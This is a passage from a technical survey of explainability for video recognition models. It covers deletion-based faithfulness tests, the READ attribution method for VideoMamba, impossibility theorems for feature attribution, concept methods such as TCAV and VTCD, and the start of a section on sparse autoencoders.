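where f is the model's probability for its top class and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals. Researchers then average this over many inputs.

Tomsett's group studied such scores on a small image classifier and found that details such as whether removed pixels were replaced with the average colour or with random colours significantly affected the results. The scores were also unreliable for individual maps. The best method on one image could be among the worst on the next, so a method's good average is weak support for any single map.

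The replacement matters because the model always receives some value in place of a removed pixel, and the score may drop only because the result looks unnatural, as with swapped backgrounds. Poolpol and colleagues measured this with a transformer that classifies breast scans slice by slice. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Attention masking makes the transformer ignore the removed patches.

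| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, HiResCAM looks no better than a random order. With attention masking, it is clearly better. The black patches lay far outside the normal range of the scans and disrupted the model wherever they were, which hid most of the difference between good and bad maps. (The top two methods also swap places between columns, but by less than the uncertainty of the measurement.)

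Video complicates this further because each way of removing a frame takes away different evidence. Replacing the frame with grey removes the objects and the movement, and adds a flash. Replacing it with a copy of the neighbouring frame keeps most of the objects but stops the movement. Shuffling the frames can create movements that never happened. For detectors that mark where an action starts and ends, *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026) fills removed steps with features from three other videos that don't contain the action. This keeps the input closer to real video, but the result depends on which videos are used.

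Another check tests whether the map depends on the model at all. Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, the method may be doing little more than tracing edges in the image. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that gives cleaner maps, failed this test.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that whether a method passes depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map of the digit could be correct for both a trained and a random network. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. They agree that a map should depend on the model, but conclude that this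 requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

### READ: following credit through a recurrence

The most detailed recent comparison on video comes from Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*. Their method, also called READ, is for VideoMamba, which updates its running state with each token:

hₛ = aₛ · hₛ₋₁ + uₛ

Here uₛ is what token s adds to the state and aₛ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. Both depend on the clip, but once the clip has gone through the model they are fixed numbers. The final state is then an ordinary sum with one term per token:

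hₙ = Σₛ (aₛ₊₁ · aₛ₊₂ ⋯ aₙ) · uₛ

Each term is exactly what one token contributed, reduced by all the decay that came after it.

VideoMamba scans the tokens in both directions. The class token comes first in the forward scan, so it receives no information from the clip. The classifier therefore relies on the backward scan, which starts with the last frame and reaches the first frame just before the class token. As a result, information from the first frame has the least time to decay.

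For example, suppose four frames have one token each, every token adds 1 to the state, and every decay factor is 0.5. By the class token's step, the contributions of frames 1 to 4 have decayed to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The first frame accounts for 53% of the 0.9375 total, the second for 27%, the third for 13% and the last for 7%, although all four frames are identical.

To get from the state to a class score, READ passes each token's contribution through the rest of the block, including a gate that multiplies each channel, and then measures how far the result pushes the class token towards the class. The model rescales the class token to a standard length before the classifier, so a contribution that only makes the vector longer should get no credit. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore use the direction in which the logit changes, averaged over the path the block moves the vector along.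 The average matters because the blocks move the vector far, typically by 24% of its length and by 97% in the first block.

A short convolution before each scan mixes neighbouring tokens, which would shift the map by about one patch, so READ next corrects for it. It then keeps only the 96 most influential channels in each block and lowers the score of any position where blocks or channels conflict. To score a whole frame, it averages the frame's tokens and divides by the square root of the amount of signal that could have arrived from that frame regardless of its content. In the four-frame example, this lowers the first frame's share from 53% to 39%, which reduces the early frames' advantage but doesn't remove it.

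### How READ compared with other maps

Trędowicz and colleagues tested the tiny, small and medium versions of VideoMamba on Something-Something v2, Kinetics-400 and COIN, a collection of instructional videos annotated with when each step takes place. They included two controls that don't depend on the model: a random map and a map that always favours the centre of the frame. The table shows insertion area minus deletion area for the small model, where higher is better. Removed parts were replaced with an average colour. The temporal columns rank whole frames, and the spatial columns rank patches within each frame.

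| Map | Temporal: SSv2 | Kinetics | COIN | Spatial: SSv2 | Kinetics | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
| Centre | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.003 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.209 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 |
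| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.467 |

The centre map beat the random map in every spatial column, because people tend to film the action in the middle of the picture. A new method that beats random maps but not the centre map may therefore reflect little more than where people point cameras. The centre map did even better when the researchers checked maps against boxes drawn around hands and objects in Something-Something. Its peak fell inside a box in 70% of frames, the same rate as integrated gradients and higher than Layer-CAM's 66%.

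MambaLRP was the most faithful method spatially on all three datasets. READ was the most faithful temporally on COIN and, very narrowly, on Kinetics. Across all 54 combinations of dataset, model size, type of ranking and way of removing tokens, the two methods' average ranks did not differ significantly in the researchers' test.

Larger differences appeared in where the maps put their peak in time. These figures are again for the small model, in per cent of clips:

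| Map | Peak on first frame: Kinetics | Peak on first frame: COIN | Peak inside annotated step: COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or random map | 6.2 | 3.1 | 44.3 |
| Layer-CAM | 86.7 | 71.7 | 17.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.7 | 9.0 | 46.0 |
| MambaLRP | 67.0 | 12.7 | 47.3 |
| READ | 28.0 | 3.7 | 53.3 |

Layer-CAM's peak fell inside the annotated step much less often than a random map's did, probably because it tends to be on the first frame. The centre map is the same in every frame, so its peak is presumably the first frame, and that peak fell inside the step in only 7.3% of clips. If Layer-CAM's first-frame peaks fell inside the step at that rate and its other peaks did so at the random map's rate, its total would be about 18%, almost exactly what it scored. READ did best, but it beat the random map by only six to nine points, depending on model size.

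Still, a peak on the first frame isn't necessarily a mistake. In the four-frame example, the first frame supplies 53% of the state, so a faithful map of the state should peak there. To find out whether the peaks depend on what the clip contains, Trędowicz and colleagues ran the model on pure noise. On the Something-Something model, MambaLRP's frame scores still fell steadily from the first frame to the last (a correlation of −0.72 with the frame number), while READ's showed no clear trend (+0.07). On the Kinetics model, READ's scores also fell (−0.29), but less steadily than those of MambaLRP (−0.51) and Layer-CAM (−0.50).

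The noise test shows that the older maps contain a pattern that has nothing to do with the action. That pattern may still reflect how the model works, because the model itself may give early frames more weight. The deletion scores don't settle whether it does. On Kinetics, MambaLRP peaked on the first frame more than twice as often as READ but had nearly the same temporal faithfulness. On Something-Something, MambaLRP had both the stronger first-frame preference and the better score. Removing READ's later corrections raised its temporal score on that dataset from 0.154 to 0.174, so the corrections made the map tidier but less faithful there.

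All four methods passed the weight-randomisation test. On Something-Something, the correlations between the small model's maps before and after randomisation were 0.06 or less. Layer-CAM passed even though its maps peaked on the first frame in 89% of those clips, which supports Yona and Greenfeld's view that the test is weak.

READ needs one forward pass through the model and no backward pass. On the medium model it adds 125 milliseconds to a prediction, compared with 143 for a fast version of MambaLRP, 194 for Layer-CAM and about 2,000 for integrated gradients. (The paper's text gives lower times for the medium model, but according to its tables those belong to the small one.) A slightly slower version of READ needs 0.06 gigabytes of memory on top of the prediction itself, compared with 7 for the fast MambaLRP.

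The sum over tokens is exact only within a block. READ combines the blocks by assuming, as an approximation, that later blocks pass on earlier contributions unchanged. The tests cover only VideoMamba with a class token, and COIN provided only 706 test clips because most of its videos have disappeared from YouTube.

READ treats the gates as given multipliers, so its map shows which tokens sent a signal through the gates, but not which parts of the clip set them. This is a further limit, because one of the researchers' own checks suggests that the gates largely determine the label. They ran one clip through the model while fixing some of the model's internal quantities to their values from another clip. Fixing the gates alone produced the other clip's label in 88% of pairs on Something-Something and 92% on Kinetics. Fixing everything that controls the recurrence except the gates did so in at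 most 2%.

### The impossibility theorems

These comparisons concern particular models and averages over many clips. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) examines what an attribution can guarantee for any model. It proves that, for a large group of methods, the attribution alone can't guarantee a better answer than guessing when the question is about a small change, such as whether the score would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly.

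The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

The main idea is visible with a single pixel. Suppose the logit is 2 when the pixel is black and 5 at its actual brightness. Completeness forces the attribution to be 3. But the logit could be rising at that brightness, falling from an earlier peak of 9, or flat, and the attribution would be 3 each time. Bilodeau's group showed that one can build such pairs of models for any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. In the language of statistical tests, the result is

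specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers for models with and without the behaviour in question, respectively. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, a sum of 1, and by the theorem no rule based on the attribution can achieve a higher sum.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the small range that the question is about, as a black baseline does when the pixel is bright. Second, the family of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

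It is more debatable whether the worst case matters, because the guarantee has to hold for every model in the family, including ones that no training run would produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained real networks, ten for each of eight datasets, and compared the attributions with the measured effect of changing one feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient and LIME, did much better on some tabular datasets but were also close to guessing on the three image datasets. These experiments changed single pixels by small amounts, whereas a deletion test wipes out whole regions, so they don't contradict the high deletion scores of MambaLRP and READ. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which isn't complete, but Grad-CAM has no guarantee of its own either.

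Later work has mostly extended the result. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an informative explanation as one that rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone had left possible. A gradient isn't informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at a single point can change without affecting the predictions on any given sample of other inputs. It becomes informative once we know that the slope is limited and can't change too quickly. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. These proofs are for tables of data, not video. They soften the earlier result by showing that a known limit on the model's complexity would help, but the video maps described above come without such a limit.

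Other theorems show conflicts between other desirable properties. Fokkema et al. (2023) proved that no single attribution method can both always point to a change that would alter the decision and stay stable when the input changes slightly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which has a computer-checked proof, deals with features that usually vary together, such as a bat and a baseball field. Equally accurate models can rank such features differently. When they do, no single ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and put every pair in order.

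Bilodeau's group recommends choosing a precise question and testing it directly on the model. To learn whether a pixel affects the score, one can change the pixel and run the model again. Their formula implies that if the score can't change faster than the pixel does, five random tries are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, that a 5% change in one pixel can move the score by more than 1%. For ten pixels that may act together, such as a small watermark, they put the number at roughly 20,000. Direct testing therefore works well for a few large regions, but a fine map of a whole clip would take too many runs to be practical.

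### What a red racket can mean

Even a perfectly faithful heat map would show only which positions the model relied on, leaving the viewer to infer what information it used from them. In one of Trędowicz's examples, a clip of someone playing tennis, READ highlights the racket and the striking arm during the swing. The model might have used the racket's shape, which is visible in a single frame, or its motion. It might even have used the court, since tokens in the later blocks also carry information from elsewhere in the clip. The map would highlight the same region in all three cases.

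In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) try to separate two of these possibilities by computing two masks instead of one. Their example is a kitchen robot whose model labels a clip "put-down plate". If the model relied on seeing the plate, it may fail when a hand covers the plate. If it relied on the downward movement, it may fail when someone puts down a lid. An ordinary heat map would look much the same in both cases.

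The first mask, Mₐ, has a value for every pixel in every frame and keeps the marked pixels sharp while blurring the rest:

x′ = Mₐ ⊙ x + (1 − Mₐ) ⊙ blur(x)

The second mask, Mₘ, has one value per frame. The method replaces every frame whose value is 0.5 or less with a copy of the nearest kept frame, which stops the movement there but leaves most objects visible. It adjusts both masks together to keep the model's noun ("plate") and verb ("put down") probable while leaving as little of the clip as possible. On most tests, removing what these masks marked lowered the model's scores faster than removing what competing methods marked, and the masks were about five times smaller than those of the strongest competitor.

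The separation is only partial. Vasu and colleagues found that the noun score affected the frame mask, and the verb score affected the pixel mask, about as strongly as the intended pairings did. Models trained on Something-Something have no separate noun and verb outputs, so for them the method pushes the frame mask towards frames with much visible movement. The method therefore partly assumes which frames matter to the model, which the map is supposed to show.

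A marked frame also doesn't necessarily mean that the model used movement. If a hand is visible in only one frame, replacing that frame with its neighbour removes the hand as well as the motion. Even when movement did matter, one number per frame can't show whether it was downward or sideways.

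## Can concepts be found in a model that is already trained?

Concept methods try to find out what a model detects in the regions that a heat map highlights, by linking its activations to patterns that people can name. After training, a researcher can choose a concept and test whether the prediction depends on it, or let an algorithm group similar activations and then work out what each group has in common. (Concept bottlenecks, in contrast, have their concepts fixed before the model gives any answer.)

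### Testing for a chosen concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, for image classifiers. The standard example is testing whether stripes matter for the label "zebra". The user collects pictures of striped things (30 can be enough) and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.

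The next step is to find out whether a small move along v would raise the zebra score. For a picture x with activations f(x), the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where h computes the zebra logit from that layer's activations. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.9.

Like any linear probe, the classifier shows only that the layer carries information about stripes. The sensitivity links that information to the zebra logit. But any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random sets, typically 500, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

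Because the score counts only signs, a concept that raises the logit very slightly in every picture gets a perfect 1. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) found that the score can also be unstable when a concept has almost no influence, because S(x) is then close to zero and small differences between example sets can flip its sign. Collecting more examples makes v more stable but can leave the score just as unstable. Their version of the score gives each picture a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the size of S(x), so an S(x) near zero counts as about one half.

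The vector's name can also be wrong. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) showed that a vector can mix several concepts, such as "striped" and "red", or represent a concept in only one part of the picture. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that different example sets lead to very different explanations of the same model. Nicolson's group still defends the method, but recommends computing vectors in several layers, checking how related concepts overlap, and plotting where in the picture each vector responds.

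### Concept examples that move

Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, adapted TCAV to video and tried it on one class, "playing tennis", in a Video Swin Transformer trained on Kinetics-400. They ran an object detector on tennis clips and cut out the people, rackets and balls. To make a still example, they repeated one cut-out for the length of a clip. Moving examples took more work because a frame often contains several people or rackets, and the cut-outs have to follow the same one throughout. The cut-outs also vary in size from frame to frame, so the researchers centred the smaller ones and padded them to the size of the largest. They checked every example by hand and ended up with 25 to 30 per concept.

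Centring preserves changes in the player's posture and the racket's angle but removes most of the object's path across the picture. The moving examples therefore represent only part of the movement a viewer would see.

Saha and colleagues used a relative version of TCAV, in which the classifier separates each concept from the others in a group. In the early layers, the still concepts scored about the same as random clips, and the random clips kept some importance up to the last layer. With moving concepts, the gap between the concepts and the random clips widened with depth until the random clips had almost no importance. When they compared the still and moving versions of the same concept directly, the moving version scored higher in most layers, and the still version had no importance in the last layer.

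This direct comparison doesn't isolate the swinging racket, because a classifier can separate frozen clips from moving ones by detecting any movement, or by detecting that a clip is frozen, which is rare in ordinary video. The resulting vector may represent "normal video" instead of "swinging racket". The random clips, which showed activities such as dining and dancing, are a better control if they also contained movement. Saha and colleagues call their results preliminary, and one class in one model can't show much about video models in general.

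### Letting an algorithm propose the concepts

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. If the model recognises tennis by the white lines of the court and nobody collects examples of white lines, the test will miss them. *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets* (Ji, Wang and Kato, 2023) avoids this by having an algorithm propose the concepts.

They cut each video of a class into supervoxels, connected blocks of similar pixels that extend over several frames, at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 blocks per video). They then run each supervoxel through the network separately, with the rest of the clip replaced by grey, and group supervoxels with similar activations. This gives 25 clusters per class, each a candidate concept. For "cooking sausages", the clusters included hands, sausages and grass. The 40 supervoxels closest to a cluster's centre serve as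 concept examples for TCAV, with random videos from HMDB51 as counterexamples.

For the class "bending back", the two highest-scoring concepts (0.94 and 0.89) showed body parts and the bending movement, while the two lowest (about 0.25) showed mostly background. This makes the explanation plausible. To test whether it is also faithful, Ji and colleagues added concepts to a blank clip or removed them from a complete one. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three 3D convolutional networks on ten Kinetics classes after five such steps.

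| Network | Complete clip | Five added: highest / random / lowest | Five removed: highest / random / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 79.6 | 58.5 / 55.8 / 52.3 | 43.5 / 45.0 / 47.7 |
| R3D | 75.6 | 46.7 / 41.3 / 41.5 | 24.4 / 28.1 / 28.1 |
| I3D | 85.6 | 61.9 / 56.7 / 55.8 | 41.9 / 44.0 / 46.3 |

On a test set of 480 videos, the highest-ranked concepts always had the largest effect after five steps, but often by only a few points. The ranking was less consistent after a single step. For I3D, removing the top concept lowered accuracy to 74.6%, while removing the bottom one lowered it to 80.2%. But adding the top concept to a blank clip gave 23.3% accuracy, slightly less than the 25.4% from adding the bottom one. The ranking worked better on KTH, a collection of simple actions such as walking and boxing, once Ji and colleagues used fewer and larger segments. Removing the top five concepts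 then lowered accuracy to 59.7%, compared with 71.7% for the bottom five.

### Video Transformer Concept Discovery

*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) introduced Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), the first method of this kind for video transformers. VTCD starts without any list of concepts, unlike Matthew Kowal's earlier method, which could only sort units by two factors chosen in advance, static and dynamic.

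The method works on one attention head at a time. Kowal and colleagues run 30 videos through the model and record the key that the head computes for every token. Within each video, they group neighbouring tokens with similar keys into about a dozen tubelets, which are connected regions that can follow an object through the clip. The grouping uses a version of k-means clustering that also takes position into account. Unlike Ji's supervoxels, which are based on pixel colours, tubelets are based on the model's activations, so an object and its shadow, for instance, can end up in one tubelet if the head computes similar keys for both.

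The next step looks for patterns that recur across videos. Kowal and colleagues average the keys within each tubelet, which gives one vector per tubelet, and put these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix T. They then approximate T by a product:

T ≈ T G C

Each column of G contains non-negative weights that add up to one, so each column of TG is a weighted average of tubelets and forms the centre of one concept. C contains the non-negative amount of each concept in each tubelet. For example, one centre might be the average of three tubelets that each follow a hand, and a tubelet showing a hand at the rim of a cup might be 0.8 of that concept and 0.2 of a cup concept. The standard form of the method, used here, has one tubelet per column of T, although the paper prints one per row.

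This is convex non-negative matrix factorisation. The ordinary version, which earlier methods used on image networks, requires data without negative numbers, but a transformer's activations include many. The convex version allows negative numbers in T as long as G and C have none. After factorisation, each concept has a mask in every video, made up of the tokens in its tubelets.

### Ranking concepts by masking many at once

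In a convolutional network, we can measure a concept's importance by setting its tokens to zero and seeing how much worse the model does. This does not work for transformers, because different heads can carry similar information and each layer adds to vectors that still contain the results of earlier layers. If one copy of the information is removed, the model can usually use the others.

Suppose that concepts A and B are each enough for the correct label and concept C is irrelevant. Masking one concept at a time never changes the label, so all three seem unimportant. If we instead mask each concept independently with a probability of one half, and repeat this thousands of times, the model fails only when A and B are both masked. This happens in about half of the runs that mask A, and likewise for B, but in only about a quarter of the runs that mask C, so A and B correctly rank above C.

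Kowal and colleagues call their version of this Concept Randomised Importance Sampling, or CRIS. It masks a large share of all concepts, across all layers and heads, and gives concept i the score

sᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ (P − Pₖ) · mᵢₖ

Here P is the model's performance without masks, Pₖ is its performance under mask k, and mᵢₖ is 1 if mask k covers concept i and 0 otherwise. They used 4,000 masks for most models. In the example, C's score is above zero because some of the masks that cover C also cover A and B. The scores are therefore useful for ranking concepts but don't measure how much each one contributes.

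To test the ranking, Kowal and colleagues removed concepts in order and measured how the model's performance changed, much as in the deletion test for heat maps. They tested a VideoMAE model trained to classify actions in Something-Something v2, and TCOW, which tracks a chosen object even while other objects hide it. The figures summarise the performance curves, and a better ranking gives lower figures when the important concepts are removed first and higher figures when the unimportant ones are.

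| Method | TCOW: important first | TCOW: unimportant first | VideoMAE: important first | VideoMAE: unimportant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops, masked one at a time | 0.174 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Random crops, ranked with CRIS | 0.166 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| VTCD (tubelets, ranked with CRIS) | 0.102 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.625 |

On VideoMAE, CRIS accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the last column, while the tubelets mainly help find concepts whose removal harms performance. Ranking by integrated gradients worked about as well as CRIS on TCOW but much worse on VideoMAE. CRIS has an advantage in this test because it estimates the effect of masking many concepts together, which is also what the test measures.

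As in the deletion test, performance could also drop because masking creates unnatural inputs. The results for the two orders of removal are good evidence against this. VideoMAE's accuracy rose as Kowal and colleagues removed up to 70% of the concepts, starting with the least important. If the zeros themselves were the main problem, accuracy should have fallen in that order too. Some concepts may still be more disruptive to remove than others, for example because they cover more tokens.

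### The pruning result

CRIS can rank attention heads as well as concepts. Kowal and colleagues used it to prune VideoMAE for six Something-Something classes in which something spills, such as "Spilling something onto something". Removing the lowest-ranked third of the heads raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.4% and reduced computation from 180.5 to 121.5 billion operations. Removing half of the heads halved computation and gave an accuracy of 37.8%.

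The ranking came from training clips and the accuracy from separate validation clips, so the gain didn't come from fitting the test data. However, the accuracy seems to cover only clips from these six classes. Pruning heads that support other classes would make the model choose a spilling class more often, which would raise this accuracy even if the model got no better at recognising spills. The experiment also doesn't compare the ranking with another way of ranking heads. It shows that the ranking can identify heads that these classes don't need, but it involves no named concepts, so it can't confirm that any name is right.

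### Inside the occluded-object tracker

TCOW is a good test case for the names because researchers know what it has to do. It receives the outline of an object in the first frame and must mark that object in every later frame, even when it is inside a pot or behind a box. VTCD found concepts in the early layers that divide the clip by position. Concepts in the middle layers followed containers and responded to collisions, and some in the late layers followed the hidden object.

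The most important concept, in the fifth layer, covered the target object and similar-looking objects near it in the picture. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the model identifies objects it might confuse with the target at this stage so that it can track the right one later. The second most important concept, in the ninth layer, followed the target through the whole video. This explanation is reasonable, but it comes from watching the highlighted regions. No experiment tested whether the ninth-layer concept depends on the fifth-layer one.

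The tracker's synthetic videos include the true outline of every object, so some of the names can be checked. The table shows the overlap between each kind of object and its best-matching concept, measured as the shared area as a percentage of the combined area.

| Source of the outline | Target | Objects in front | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from random crops | 3.0 | 31.5 | 43.3 |
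| Concepts from VTCD | 19.2 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| TCOW's own output | 36.8 | 76.8 | 78.2 |

VTCD's container concept was nearly as accurate as the tracker's own output, which supports the name "container". The best match for the target was only about half as good as that output. Because this check selects the best concept from a large collection, it shows that a container concept exists but does not confirm the names of the other concepts.

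For most models no such outlines exist, and people name a concept by looking at a few clips. For "dropping something into something", VideoMAE's most important concept covered the object until the drop, then both the object and its container. The second most important concept covered a ring around the container's opening. One could name the first concept "dropping event" or "object near a hand or container". Both names would fit the same clips, but only "dropping event" implies that the concept involves movement.

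Li and colleagues developed a test for part of this problem with their white ball. They choose the starting points so that the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the screen at every moment, however it moves. A static feature then has the same average activation at every time step, so this average can't vary with the ball's speed. If a direction's activation varies with speed across 3,000 videos, the direction must combine several frames. The test correctly found no such directions in DINOv2, which processes each frame separately. The test can't establish the right name for a direction, because a feature that varies with speed might encode some other aspect of the motion.

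VTCD will miss some concepts. Tubelets are compact regions, and Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that the method has difficulty with concepts that aren't in one place. Camera movement and lighting are likely examples. A complete list of concepts would also be too long to read, because VTCD can find several in every head of every layer. Ramaswamy and colleagues found in studies with people that explanations became much less useful with more than 32 concepts.

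### Concepts shared between models

If models with different training develop the same concept, it is less likely to be an accident of one model or one choice of settings. Kowal and colleagues searched for such concepts, which they call Rosetta concepts, in four models: TCOW, VideoMAE trained with action labels, VideoMAE trained without them, and InternVideo, which learned from videos and images with text. They compared the masks of concepts on the same videos:

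R = (area covered by all the concepts) / (area covered by at least one)

Kowal and colleagues kept only the most important 15% of each model's concepts and required R to be above 0.15. This left 40 matches across all four models, with an average R of 0.171, compared with 0.006 for all possible combinations. They consider this gap a sign that the matches are significant. But the average was bound to be far above 0.006, because every match had to exceed 0.15. It would be more informative to compare the 40 matches with the number that would pass the same threshold by chance.

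All four models had concepts for position in their early layers and for individual objects in their middle layers. All except TCOW, whose training videos were synthetic, had concepts that followed hands. Three models, including the VideoMAE trained without labels, had a concept that picked out containers before anything fell into them. The object concepts also work as a crude segmentation method on real videos from another dataset, DAVIS'16, with an overlap of 43% to 46%. This suggests they follow objects in general, not just in the clips used to find them.

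Like heat maps, though, matching masks show only where concepts are active, not what they encode. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) similarly points out that studies comparing whole models mostly establish whether the models overlap, not which properties they share. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) goes further than matching masks by learning one set of concepts that can reconstruct the activations of several models. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) suggests that not everything is universal. It compared a wider selection of video encoders and found two clusters, one closer to language and the other better at geometric tasks.

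### Heads that work together

Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, applied the same idea of random masking to newer encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2. In each of 3,000 trials, they disabled a random quarter of the 384 attention heads, then trained a new linear classifier on what was left. They disabled each head by replacing its output with its average over many videos, which is probably less disruptive than replacing it with zeros.

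The resulting ranking held up on other tasks. They ranked V-JEPA's heads by their importance for recognising actions, and removing the top quarter lowered accuracy by 34.3 points on actions and by 30.6 points on objects. Removing the bottom quarter raised both slightly. (Because of the new classifier, these figures show whether the information is still available, and an existing action model might not use it in the same way.)

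Yet in V-JEPA, disabling a set of local heads, which mostly connect tokens close together in space and time, did more damage than disabling the same number of top-ranked heads. Redundancy could explain this. If ten heads carry the same information, a random quarter of all heads will include all ten only about once in a million trials, so each head will look unimportant even though losing all ten would be very damaging. CRIS still works with a few redundant copies but can fail when there are many.

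### When a concept has no single direction

TCAV assumes that one vector can represent a concept. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, found that this assumption fails for the direction of motion in two large video encoders. They trained a linear probe to read the direction of motion, removed the part of the activations it used, and repeated this with new probes until they did no better than chance. This took roughly 40 to 50 rounds in the middle layers. They then tried to change the activations to make the probes report a different direction of motion. Changing them along a single probe's direction left an average error of more than 80°, where random answers would give 90°. Changing them along all the probes' directions together reduced the error to less than 0.5°.

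A TCAV vector for "moving left" could therefore separate its examples well but capture only a small part of what the model encodes. Its score might be close to neutral even if the prediction depends heavily on leftward motion. Joseph and colleagues measured the effect with probes rather than action labels, so their experiment doesn't show how much a classifier depends on this information.

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports much easier control. Alam trained a probe on layer 5 of VideoMAE to tell physically possible events from impossible ones, with 70% accuracy. Adding the probe's vector to the activations made the probe classify every test clip as impossible, and subtracting it made the probe classify every clip as possible. However, the probe's score is w · x plus a constant, where w is the vector and x is the activations,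 so adding a large enough multiple of w will always change the classification to impossible, whatever w represents. Adding the vector in later layers had no effect, which Alam takes as evidence that the physics representation is localised, but changes to later layers can't affect a probe in layer 5. A real test would need an output that wasn't used to find the vector, such as the label from an action classifier.

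### From a ranking to an account of use

Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that finding and ranking concepts is not enough to describe the model's computations. Suppose a method has found a genuine hand concept and ranked it first for "dropping something into something". The model might use it to detect that the hand lets go, to locate the object, or to rule out classes without hands. Masking the concept would lower the score in all three cases, so the ranking does not show how the model uses it.

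*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) measures how concepts in an image model affect each other. It clusters activations into concepts separately in each layer, then uses a version of TCAV between layers to estimate how much each earlier concept contributes to each later one. These estimates form a graph that leads from simple concepts to the final label. For the tracker, such a graph could show whether the ninth-layer concept for the target depends on the fifth-layer concept for look-alikes. But its connections would still measure sensitivity to small changes along single vectors, and Joseph's results make such measurements doubtful for motion.

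## Can a model's hidden features be separated and named?

TCAV attaches a name to one direction, and VTCD attaches a name to one group of tokens. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to give a more complete account by rewriting every activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning that a person can name.

### Why single units rarely have one meaning

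It would be simpler to name the units themselves, the individual numbers in a token's vector. But a unit usually responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition: a network has to represent more features than it has units, so it stores them as overlapping directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this hypothesis as

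x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where x is an activation vector of n numbers and each f is the direction of one feature. There are many more features than units (m is much larger than n), but nearly all the amounts a are zero for any one input.

Suppose a model has only two units and represents a hand as (1, 0), a cup as (−0.5, 0.87) and a ball as (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit is 1 for a hand and −0.5 for both a cup and a ball, so it has no single meaning. We can still tell which object is present, because the dot product of the units' values with that object's direction is 1, while the dot product with each of the other two directions is −0.5. This works less well when objects appear together. The vectors for a hand and a cup add up to (0.5, 0.87), which is the opposite of the vector for a ball, and the dot products for hand and cup drop to 0.5. Superposition therefore only works if few features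 are active at once.

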